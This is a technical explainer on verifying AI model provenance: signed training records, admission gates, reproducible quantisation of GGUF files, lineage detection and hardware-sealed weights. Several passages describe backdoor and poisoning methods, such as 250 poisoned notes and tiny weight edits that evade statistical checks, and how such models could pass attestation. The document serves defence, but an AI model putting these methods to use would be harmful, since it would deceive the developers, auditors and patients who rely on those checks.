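These were short jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing a larger model can take minutes, but training it takes much longer.

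Vandendriessche and colleagues also claim that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files. The digests make this claim plausible, but the paper's security evaluation is a written analysis of possible attacks and contains no detection rates. They acknowledge several gaps. The platform checks whether a dataset has a valid structure, but not whether someone has poisoned it. An attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the training. The record also doesn't yet include digests of the platform's own code, so F can't tell whether someone has modified the platform.

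The platform holds the private signing key. It uses one key pair for all jobs and shares the public key with anyone who wants to check a record. B can't forge a record without the private key, but anyone who stole it could forge one for any developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the private key in dedicated secure hardware and replacing the key regularly.

The AIBoMGen paper also suggests that in a real deployment, each organisation could control its own private key. This would limit the damage if a key were stolen, but it could undo the main benefit of the design. If B holds the key, B can sign a record for a training run that never took place. The platform would have to add its own signature to prevent that.

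If B ran the platform, F would be back to taking B's word. Vandendriessche and colleagues instead imagine a cloud service backed by a government consumer protection agency. F should still check the signatures with its own software, because an attacker who controlled the platform could make all four checks in AIBoMGen's interface report success, including the one that recomputes the digests of all stored files.

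### Keeping a model out until somebody has checked its records

Records protect E only if somebody acts on them. In ordinary software, companies use admission control, in which a program applies fixed rules to decide whether a component may enter a system. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a check of this kind that a language model would have to pass before a company trained it further or put it into service.

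The gate examines two sets of signed claims. Training claims describe how the developer made the model, including the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims cover the finished product's digest and file format, any code that comes with it, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs. The developer ties the claims to the model's digest, so nobody can attach the claims for B's summariser to a different file.

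When C's compressed model reaches D, the gate first checks the format and rejects unsafe ways of loading the file. It verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the software packages and model files for malicious code. D can also feed in warnings from its security tools, such as an alert about an unexpected attempt to contact an outside server. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the reasons.

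The gate quarantines a model with missing claims rather than rejecting it outright. Tan and colleagues don't assume that every genuine model will come with signed provenance, so they leave unclear cases to a person. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or evidence of its origin. If the model then launches unexpected programs in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the gate can block it.

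D could reasonably be stricter with medical notes and refuse any model that lacks a complete record. Most models lack one, so D would then have few to choose from.

The permissions claim may be the most useful part for E. If B declares that the summariser needs no network access, D can block its access to outside systems without worrying that this will break it.

Nobody knows yet how well the gate works, because Tan and colleagues' position paper only describes a plan for testing it. They intend to try it on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. One of their measures, the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires, could make the gate look better than it is, because a model can still get through when a rule fires.

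The gate also wouldn't have helped Cursor's customers, because they never load Composer 2 themselves. Their only option would have been to ask for the same information in their contracts.

### A draft standard that reaches from training data to replies

AIBoMGen covers only training, and it can't yet link the records of successive jobs. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain for the IETF to consider. It includes signed records for the training data, the weights, any compression, the deployment and each reply. Each record contains the previous record's digest, so E could start with a summary and follow the chain back to the training data.

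The data record is more detailed than AIBoMGen's. The developer hashes each document separately and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all of them. The developer can then prove that a particular document was in the training data without revealing the rest. But it can't use the tree to prove that a document was absent, which a patient who had refused consent would want to know.

Sharif also says that CycloneDX and SPDX lists come without cryptographic verification. This is true of the formats themselves, but AIBoMGen shows that a platform can sign such a list and link it to digests.

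Sharif's draft has a serious gap for models built on another developer's model. It mentions fine-tuning as an optional stage, but the chain has no record for that stage. The record for the weights refers to the training data and has no field for a base model. Cursor could have filled in every field for Composer 2, citing its own code data, without mentioning Kimi.

Many of the entries are also the developer's own claims. In Sharif's example, the developer states in the data record that all documents are licensed and that screening found no poisoned ones. The verification procedure checks the signatures and the links between records, but nobody checks whether those statements are true. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who obtained the developer's main key could forge the whole chain.

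The draft has no official standing. Individuals can submit such drafts to the IETF, and each version is valid for at most six months. Sharif submitted the first version on 31 March 2026, and it expired on 2 October. The IETF tells readers in its standard notice to cite drafts only as work in progress.

### Valid records for a poisoned model

All these schemes can accurately record how a model was trained without detecting that its training data was poisoned. Suppose an attacker slips 250 poisoned notes into B's dataset before B uploads it. Sharif cites research in which about that many documents were enough to compromise language models, regardless of their size. AIBoMGen hashes the poisoned dataset, trains the model and signs an accurate record. D's gate checks that the record is complete and admits the summariser, which now has a backdoor.

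If the attacker controls the training platform, the record can be false as well. F can't expose the fraud by repeating the training, because the weights would differ even if the record were true.

Cesarano and Monperrus therefore argue that the existing frameworks, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), only shift the buyer's trust to whoever signed the record of how a producer made its software. SLSA is a set of graded requirements that builds on such records. An attacker who gains control of the signer, or of the training environment that the signer vouches for, can produce valid provenance for a poisoned model.

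Something similar happened in early 2026 to LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. Attackers compromised a component in its automated build system and used it to publish a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can still issue valid signatures, because the malicious release comes from the legitimate system.

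Their reply is to repeat every step that gives the same result each time. F could clean and tokenize B's raw notes with the same software and compare the result with the dataset the platform recorded. F could also repeat the conversion of the trained weights into the release format, and C's compression. If all the digests match, F has to trust the platform only about the training itself.

This would catch an attacker who added the 250 notes after B had cleaned the data, because F's dataset would have a different digest. It wouldn't catch notes that were already in the raw data, since F would process them exactly as B did. F would also need B's exact software versions and access to the medical notes, which B may not be allowed to share.

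So the reply shrinks the problem but leaves the hardest part, which is checking the training. Training creates the weights, and it is the step an attacker would most like to control. One of the two checks Cesarano and Monperrus mention is to train the model again and see whether the result falls within the expected range. But a backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary inputs probably wouldn't push the test scores outside that range.

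The other way is to have secure hardware attest the training run. F would then depend on the chip's manufacturer instead of the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to require this at first, citing its cost, its dependence on particular hardware and past attacks on Intel's secure processors. Neither approach yet works for the largest training runs.

The records also fit some models badly. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, in-toto and SLSA assume that each product has a single parent and that the same inputs always give the same output. But developers often merge several models into one or train one model to imitate another. If B merged two summarisers, the result could inherit a flaw from either, and F would need to trace both summarisers.

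### Comparing weights when there are no records

Many developers won't supply any records. Cesarano and Monperrus list some reasons: data licences can forbid disclosure, the training method may be a trade secret, and admitting what went into a model can expose a company to lawsuits. F may still learn something from the weights.

Cursor updated all of Composer 2's parameters during reinforcement learning, so even a separate digest for each layer would probably not match Kimi K2.5's. Two models with completely different digests can still have similar parameter values. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, checks for this similarity.

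The kit first compares the models' architectures, meaning the number, size and arrangement of their layers. If the specifications are identical, it classifies the models as related and stops. This is fast but looks risky, since a developer could copy a published architecture and train the weights from scratch. If the architectures don't show whether the models are related, the kit compares the weights in five ways.

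| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How the lists of numbers that represent tokens (embeddings) relate to one another |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | The sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in training |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | Small layers that rescale values and change little during fine-tuning |
| Layer Energy Profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
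| Weight-Value Cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The last signal is the easiest to interpret because separately trained models show almost no correlation between their weights, even when they have the same architecture. The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1. If it can't calculate one of them, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others.

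The score does not take the tokenizer into account. The StableLM and Pythia model families use the same tokenizer, although neither descends from the other. If Moonshot's staff did find that Composer 2 and Kimi had identical tokenizers, that was a good reason to ask whether Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but it did not prove that it was.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. The related pairs included fine-tuned and compressed versions, and the unrelated ones included models that merely shared a tokenizer or copied a popular design. With a threshold of 0.70, the kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. It found 94.6% of the related pairs, and 98.1% of the pairs it called related were related. By these figures, it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

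It found every ordinary fine-tune and every compressed copy. According to Help Net Security, all four errors involved extreme changes to a model's structure, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes explain the misses better than the false match. The description of the test doesn't mention any models altered to hide their origin, which a dishonest developer might try.

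The kit can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models. If the rate of one false match in 56 unrelated pairs held, a search of the whole database would return about two or three false matches. A single error is too little data to estimate that rate well, so F should treat a match from a search as a lead and then compare the two models in detail.

The kit would give F part of what B's signed release lacks. If B shares its weights, F can compare them with A's to test whether B started from A's model, without relying on a training platform. The comparison runs on an ordinary processor.

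A match shows that two models are related, but not that one is an unaltered copy of the other. If an attacker had added a backdoor to B's model by changing 0.02% of its parameters, as in the attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu, the two versions would still appear closely related, and F would need a digest to tell them apart. A similarity score also doesn't show which model came first, so F would have to rely on release dates or signed records.

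Help Net Security cites Composer 2 as an example of the layered origins that make such a tool useful. But Cursor's customers can't use it on Composer 2, because the tool requires the model's weights and they can access the model only through Cursor's software. Cursor, or an auditor with its permission, would have to run the comparison and report the result.

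## Checking compressed copies: a census of 200 Hugging Face repositories

A similarity score can show F that C's compressed summariser descends from B's, but C could still have altered it. F can check for alterations by re-derivation, which means repeating the compression on B's file and comparing the resulting bytes with C's. This is possible because compression, unlike training, is plain arithmetic on a finished file.

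Programmers call this practice reproducible builds in ordinary software. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can now reproduce over 96% of its packages in continuous tests, according to Liu and Tsai's October 2026 preprint, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They tried to find out how many popular compressed models would pass a similar test.

### How block quantisation works

C would probably use llama.cpp, the open-source software behind the GGUF format. In an example from the manual for its compression tool, *quantize*, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters shrinks from 32.1 to 4.9 gigabytes in a common format called Q4_K_M. In the manual's benchmark, the compressed model generates text about two and a half times as fast as a 16-bit copy.

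The tool divides the weights into small blocks. It stores one scale for each block and a short whole-number code for each weight. When the model runs, the software multiplies code by scale to get back roughly the original weight. Four bits allow only 16 different codes, so a lot depends on the scale. Here is an invented block of four weights with codes from −8 to 7. (Real blocks are larger, and some formats store a second number per block.)

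| Original weight | Code at scale 0.065 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.07 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2 | 0.130 | 2 | 0.14 |
| −0.32 | −5 | −0.325 | −5 | −0.35 |
| 0.48 | 7 | 0.455 | 7 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.130 | 1 | 0.07 |

The scale 0.065 gives the smaller total squared error, 0.00195 against 0.0028, so the tool would choose it. But if the model's replies depend heavily on the third weight, and the tool therefore counts that weight's squared error ten times, it would choose 0.07 instead. C can supply such priorities in a calibration file, which llama.cpp calls an importance matrix. C makes the file by running the model over sample text and collecting statistics on how much each weight matters.

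### What F needs to repeat the compression

| Input | What F has to know |
|---|---|
| Source weights | The exact full-precision file that C compressed |
| Per-tensor recipe | The format C chose for each tensor (one of the grids of numbers that make up the weights) |
| Calibration file | The exact file, or the fact that C used none |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The versions C packed into the GGUF file |
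| Build environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings |

The recipe needs its own entry because "Q4_K_M" names a mixture of formats. The tool assigns a format to each tensor, and C can override any of these assignments.

Even a missing chat template can badly degrade a model's performance. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested two GGUF files of a coding model, both published without a chat template. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks as published, and 98 and 101 with the right template.

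The build environment matters because it can affect rounding. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 in two steps, because the product, 5.6088, first rounds to 5.61. The fused operation gives 0.0088. If two scales are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the tool picks, and that may change the codes.

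Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor (the type made by Intel and AMD). With default settings, the two copies had different bytes in three of the four formats they tried. When they switched fusing off, the copies matched in all four. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from no change. A proposal to switch fusing off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

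A similar problem has occurred outside AI. *Resolve #883*, from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, describes a program whose output stopped matching bit for bit when Apple's compiler began fusing operations by default in version 14. The engineers fixed it with the same setting.

### What 198 repositories disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, the Q4_K_M version where there was one, and downloaded only its header, the opening part that describes the file's contents.

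No repository in the census passed the recorded-inputs test. To pass, a repository had to make the source weights and any calibration file available and record both the compression tool's version and the build environment.

| Finding | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Counted in the census | 198 |
| Source weights and calibration data obtainable | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must contain full-precision weights | 111 |
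| Model card names the llama.cpp release | 19 |
| All the inputs recorded | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the tool's version or the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards too. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, 18 of them because two publishers include it in their standard text. No card named the compiler, processor type or fusing setting. Publishers can disclose more. IBM, for example, describes its conversion workflows publicly and names the release it used for its Granite 4.2 models.

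The test is also stricter than necessary for some files. Of the 198 files, 154 use formats for which the tool searches for the best scale, and a different environment may well change their bytes. Liu and Tsai didn't establish that the environment affects the other 44.

On the other hand, 148 is probably too high. Liu and Tsai counted the source as available if the repository named a base model with public weights. If C's page named A's model as its base, C would pass even if B had never released the fine-tuned weights that F would need to compress. The stricter count of 111 avoids this problem. For both counts, Liu and Tsai also assumed that a file with no trace of a calibration file was made without one, although the tool has an option to hide that trace.

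### Rebuilding the published files

Without a record of the environment, F can still try several likely builds and check whether any of them reproduces C's file. A match is good evidence even if F guessed the build, because the chance of matching the digest by accident is negligible. If none of the builds match, C may have tampered with the file, or F may not have tried the right build.

Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, all from bartowski, an uploader who discloses more than most. Each repository contained full-precision weights, a calibration file, a Q4_K_M file and a file in the eight-bit format Q8_0, and its card listed the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai compared the files tensor by tensor and ignored the descriptive data, because the tool writes the calibration file's local path there.

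The table gives the number of tensors that matched. "Card only" means the named release, the published calibration file and the tool's standard recipe.

| File | Tensors in file | x86, card only | x86, actual recipe | Arm, actual recipe, default build | Arm, actual recipe, fusing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
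| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one of the eight files from the cards alone, and none of the Q4_K_M files. For the Qwen3.5 models, the uploader had kept some tensors in 32 bits and stored others more precisely than the standard recipe does. The cards didn't mention this, but the headers of the finished files list every tensor's format. Once Liu and Tsai copied those formats, seven of the eight files matched on x86, where the default build leaves fusing off. On Arm they had to switch it off, and five matched. Two of the Arm failures were harmless because the files differed only in one tensor,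 which stored zeros under different codes.

The eighth file, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, was made with an older llama.cpp release that adapts its compression code to the processor of the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, but the best reproduced only half the tensors, and they never found the uploader's settings. F would have the same trouble with an old file from C if C no longer had the machine, even if C were honest and willing to help.

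These are small numbers from one cooperative uploader. The result isn't limited to Qwen, though, because bartowski's compressed copy of IBM's Granite model did match in full once Liu and Tsai copied its recipe. Patodiya's work provides better evidence that guessing often succeeds. She rebuilt nine low-bit files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. All nine matched tensor for tensor, even though the library had no record of the build environment and she probably used a newer version of llama.cpp. One matched only after she changed the format of 32 tensors, because the standard recipe had changed since the original file was made. None of the nine used a calibration file, which made them easier to rebuild.

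If F copies the recipe from C's header, a match proves that C followed that recipe, but F has still accepted C's choice of which tensors to compress most.

### Why C must supply the calibration file

F may not be able to recompute C's calibration file exactly, even if C names the text it used. Liu and Tsai tested this on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, using the same weights, the same llama.cpp release and an identical copy of the text. All 186 entries in their calibration file had the right names and token counts, but none matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055%.

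When Liu and Tsai compressed the model with their own calibration file and kept every other input the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed, which was enough to make the comparison fail. Switching fusing off didn't help, and an Arm and an x86 processor also gave different results from each other. Liu and Tsai suspect that the uploader computed the file in a way they hadn't tried.

So C has to publish the exact calibration file and sign its digest. The GGUF header isn't enough here either. According to *quantize.cpp* in llama.cpp's source code, the header can hold the names of the calibration file and its dataset, but C could later put a different file under the same name.

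### What C should sign

C's signature on its compressed weights, 7c1e, doesn't prove that C compressed them faithfully from B's weights, c207. C could plant a backdoor during compression, sign the result and still cite B's release. To check, someone has to compress B's weights again and compare the result with C's.

Liu and Tsai propose that C sign a manifest of everything that went into the compression. For the summariser it might look like this (the values are invented):

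| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| B's weights | c207 |
| 16-bit GGUF made from them | 83d2 |
| Recipe | A list with the format of every tensor |
| Calibration file | 4f9b |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 90ab, d45f |
| Build environment | llama.cpp b10448, gcc compiler, x86, fusing off |
| Compressed weights | 7c1e |

Their own manifest starts at the second row, since C usually converts the model to a 16-bit GGUF before compressing it. F has to repeat that conversion too, because C could otherwise make its changes during it. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and reproduced the published file exactly.

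Independent rebuilders would then repeat the compression and post signed reports in a transparency log. D and E could read the reports without rebuilding anything. If the inputs allow only one correct result, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file. But the rebuilders need B's weights. If B keeps them private, only someone B trusts can repeat the compression, and E must again rely on F.

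None of the signing and attestation standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or a usable description of the build environment. The software framework SLSA has general fields that could hold both, so the manifest might not need a new standard.

F may as well rebuild the whole model rather than a random sample, because a sample can miss small changes and F would still have to download all the source weights to confirm their digest. llama.cpp groups weights into superblocks of 256, so a model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million superblocks. If C altered *m* of *N* superblocks and F checks *k* at random, the chance of catching C is approximately 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). For a 95% chance, F has to check about 810,000 superblocks if C altered 100, and 95% of the model if C altered only one.

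### When the rebuild doesn't match

If F can't find C's build environment, it could still measure how far the two files differ. Differences between honest builds are usually tiny. In one test by Liu and Tsai, these differences affected 0.22% of the weights and typically moved them by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a four-bit code by one step moved a weight about 20 times as far. A simple threshold caught every model in which Liu and Tsai had altered at least 0.2% of the weights at random.

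Even in a small model, 0.2% of the weights is about two million, and an attacker wouldn't choose them at random. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the stored values for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All their statistical checks missed the edit. It worked on only two of the three prompts they tried, but a single wrong word in a medical summary can be serious. Sharif's draft for the IETF would record an error tolerance for each layer, and an edit this narrow could pass that kind of check too. Requiring an exact match rules out such edits, so Liu and Tsai want llama.cpp to produce the same output on every machine.

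F can't use an exact match to detect a source model built to behave normally at full precision and turn harmful when compressed, because compressing that model honestly produces the harmful version. F also can't determine from a match whether C chose its calibration file in good faith. Liu and Tsai's results don't cover compression methods that run on graphics processors, and those methods may not give repeatable output.

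### Faithful copies that don't work

A compressed file can match its maker's description exactly and still be useless. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on short programming tasks. Seven of them, all heavily compressed versions of small models, each solved at most 6 of the 164 tasks in the full test. She had rebuilt five of these seven, so she could show that the standard compression procedure had ruined those models and that nobody had corrupted the files.

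Using a calibration file often helped. For a coding model with three billion parameters, it raised the number of tasks solved from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four compression levels that had failed. But a sibling model half the size still worked after the same procedure without calibration, so F can't tell whether a file works from the procedure used to make it.

In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another uploader's working ones and wrongly concluded that the library's conversions were defective. She hadn't taken into account that the other uploader had used calibration files. F could make the same mistake and accuse C of tampering when C had only skipped a step.

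Her 15-task screening test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card. She later rechecked 66 files that had passed and found none broken. The test covers only Python programming, so for the summariser, F would have to write a similar test with medical notes and run it on C's compressed file, even if B's original had already passed.

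## Sealing weights to approved machines: Weight Custody Manifest and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

F can rebuild C's file to confirm that C compressed B's weights faithfully, but F still doesn't know whether D's servers have loaded that file. B may also want to keep its weights private, but D needs them to run the model. Hardware attestation, a statement signed by a processor about which software it has loaded, helps with both problems. B can seal its weights, which means encrypting them so that only a machine in an approved state receives the key. E can refuse to send notes to any other machine.

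### From measured boot to the key

The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because computing directly on encrypted data isn't yet practical for large models. Sealing therefore needs a part of the server that D can't read. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can set up a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory even the operating system outside it can't read. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running models this way, the hardware also disables debugging inside the enclave, so D can't pause the program and copy out the weights.

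As in the start-up cascade that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each program measures the next one before starting it. It passes the digest to a security chip, which keeps a running value in a register. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only ask the chip to update it:

new value = H(old value, digest of the next program)

Here H is a hash function. With invented digests, an honest start and one with an altered operating system look like this:

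| Program measured | Digest, honest start | Register | Digest, altered start | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 3a9c | 71d2 | 3a9c | 71d2 |
| Operating system | b804 | 0e6f | 19c7 | a450 |
| Serving software | 52e1 | f93b | 52e1 | 2dd8 |

The serving software is genuine both times, but the final values differ because the chip computes each value from the previous one. D has no practical way to return the register to f93b.

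To keep D from reusing old evidence, the key service answers every request with a new random number, called a challenge, which the processor includes in what it signs.

The model mostly runs on a GPU with its own memory, which the processor's evidence doesn't cover. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can isolate their memory and sign their own evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use them. The GPU can receive the key directly, while the main processor passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, both chips can run an enclave, and the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. D could also attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's enclave, but the weights would then travel to the GPU unencrypted, which the paper calls "not airtight".

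The key service now checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that f93b is among its reference values. If all the checks pass, it sends the weights' decryption key, encrypted with a temporary public key that the enclave created and included in its evidence. Only that enclave has the matching private key, so if D forwards evidence from an approved machine on behalf of an unapproved one, the unapproved machine can't decrypt the reply.

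In practice, one key usually encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the service, encrypts the first. The service then has to decrypt only the first key, which is a few bytes long, however large the model is.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why D can't simply store the key on its servers. An enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key that disappears when the machine stops. Hosts start and stop machines often, and each new machine has to be given the lasting key. In an ordinary cluster, a secrets service gives that key to any program whose identity the cluster's management system confirms. D runs the management system, so B would have to trust D about the program's identity.

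### How the Weight Custody Manifest works

In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells systems that run AI inside enclaves, published an open format for these release conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the format is meant for companies that fine-tune open models on their own data and for AI labs whose customers insist on running a valuable model on their own infrastructure. At present the labs can only write their conditions into a contract, which they have no technical means to enforce once a customer has the weights.

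The manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy that the builder, B, and a custodian both sign. The custodian runs the key service. Suppose auditor F is the custodian, since B wouldn't want D to decide whether D gets the key.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e |
| Accepted serving software | f93b |
| Evidence required | Main processor and GPU |
| Signed by | B and F |

C has to see B's weights unencrypted to compress them, so sealing starts only after C has finished. B encrypts the compressed file and sends it to D, which can store and copy it but can't read it. When one of D's machines starts, it requests a challenge from F's key service and goes through the steps above. A machine with any measurement other than f93b gets no key.

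Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, demonstrates this in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. His program created a manifest, signed it with both keys and requested the model key twice. The key service released the key for the approved measurement but refused it for one representing modified serving software, citing the missing measurement. The service must know in advance which manifest to accept, because otherwise D could write and sign its own.

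The demonstration is weak evidence that the system works, because it used no secure hardware. The service and the protected program ran in one ordinary Python process with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The public test suite doesn't test real hardware either. The reference software passes all 91 checks, which are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, but the suite uses synthetic certificates for the processor evidence and skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the suite a self-test rather than independent certification.

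OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100, and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. That is better evidence, but OPAQUE stands to gain if B and D adopt the format. Intel has an interest too, because its investment arm is among the backers OPAQUE (2026) listed in a funding announcement. Help Net Security advises builders to run a separate test on the machine they plan to use.

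WCM also lets B and F withdraw access. A machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals, or stop serving and wipe the key from memory. The length of the interval is a compromise between withdrawing access quickly and tolerating outages. If D's machines renew every six hours, D can keep serving for up to six hours after F decides to refuse the next renewal. A five-minute interval would let B cut D off almost at once, but any outage of F's key service longer than five minutes would leave E without summaries.

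Renewal also depends on the machine having a clock that D can't slow down, and on the serving software really erasing the key. Siddique points out that a program can mark a key as deleted while leaving it in memory.

More importantly, the scheme depends on the approved software being trustworthy. If the program with measurement f93b can export its weights, D can use that function and every check will still pass. B therefore has to read the serving software closely before approving its measurement.

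### Keeping the key and checking the loader

Anthropic published its design with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) in June 2025. Like WCM, the design exchanges evidence for a key, but it includes more guidance for B on where to keep the key and whom to trust with the software.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| B's account at the cloud company that hosts the model | Easy to set up, and some services can already check enclaves | An intruder in the account can change the release policy |
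| A machine that B controls | An intruder in the cloud account can't touch the policy | B must secure an outside connection and write the evidence check correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, as some enclaves have no lasting storage |

Under the first option, an attacker can read the weights without attacking an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights and the key's entry, joins the list of those allowed to decrypt, and reads the weights. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the paper follows a report by the research organisation RAND that in effect requires the third option.

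B can reduce the risk under any of them by logging each release of the key. For especially risky models, it can also keep the service offline except when a machine needs to start. Unlike WCM's renewals, though, taking the service offline can't stop a machine that already has the key.

The program in the enclave is a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. D can use the same loader for many models, so it doesn't need new software for each customer, but this weakens the evidence for E. If E checks a measurement and gets f93b, E knows which loader D runs but not which weights are in it. For E to learn that, the loader would have to add the digest of the decrypted weights to the signed evidence, or F would have to tell E which key it released. The measurement also covers a system prompt that is part of the loader's files, but not one that D adds to each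 request.

E also needs its own check, because B's key release protects only the weights. In the simpler of the paper's two arrangements, D decrypts E's notes and passes them to the enclave, so D can read them. In the other, E's software checks the enclave's evidence, then encrypts each note with the public key in that evidence so that only the enclave can read it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* draws on the Anthropic paper to argue that attestation has to be mutual when both the model and the data are private.

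B, D and E all have something to lose if the loader leaks data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all three must be able to audit its source code. If only B and D share the code, E can't audit it, so open source suits E better. Auditing the source isn't enough, though, because whoever compiles it could add code that the source doesn't contain. If B compiles the loader, E can't rule out an added function that copies notes to B, and if D compiles it, the function might copy the weights to D.

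The paper's best answer is a reproducible build, as Liu and Tsai proposed for compressed models. Here every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the enclave. Where that isn't possible, the parties can analyse the finished program or rely on one that a third party has built and checked. The build tools need checking too. In 2016, researchers showed that the tools for one kind of Intel enclave were downloaded from a website over an unprotected connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

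NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* asks for less, letting the parties agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. But it also says that NVIDIA's system doesn't protect against a malicious image from the model provider or an application that logs its inputs, and that some deployments may still need a source review, especially where code handles customers' data. The summariser handles such data, so the two documents lead to much the same advice for E.

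Neither the WCM tests nor the paper resolves how to protect a model too large for one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the GPU as a single device and leave the connections between GPUs out of scope. Compressed to four bits per weight, B's summariser might well fit on one GPU. At the same compression, Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, would need about 520 gigabytes, or at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The weights or intermediate results would then have to travel between GPUs, and every link would need protection.

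Encrypting whatever passes between processor and GPU also slows the server. For a summariser, most of the delay should occur during loading, because the weights cross the connection once and then stay in the GPU's memory, and a medical note is tiny compared with the weights.

### When B ships an update

Suppose B retrains the summariser in June. C compresses the new weights, and their digest is 88b4. B encrypts them under a new key, and B and F sign a new manifest. F's key service starts accepting it, and D downloads the new file. D's serving software hasn't changed, so its measurement is still f93b. If E checked only that measurement, it would miss the change of model.

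| Change | Weights | Serving software | Who must act before D can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B retrains the model | 7c1e becomes 88b4 | f93b | B encrypts the file; B and F sign a new manifest |
| D updates its serving software | 88b4 | f93b becomes 6ac5 | B and F review the software and accept 6ac5 |
| D edits a prompt outside the measured files | 88b4 | 6ac5 | Nobody |

The second row could delay urgent security fixes. If somebody finds a security hole in the serving software, D will want to fix it the same day. But the repaired software has a new measurement, and a machine restarted with it can't get the key until B and F approve that measurement. Until then, D must either keep running software with a known hole or take the summariser offline. B and F could agree in advance to review urgent fixes within hours, though a rushed review is more likely to miss an export function.

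For an ordinary update, the manifest can accept both f93b and 6ac5 while D moves its machines over one by one. B and F then sign a new version of the manifest without f93b. Any machines still running the old software lose the model at their next renewal.

B must also withdraw the March manifest. D still has the encrypted March file and could go back to the March model if F's key service keeps accepting the old manifest. D might do so because the June version is slower, but F may have approved the June model because the March one gave made-up doses.

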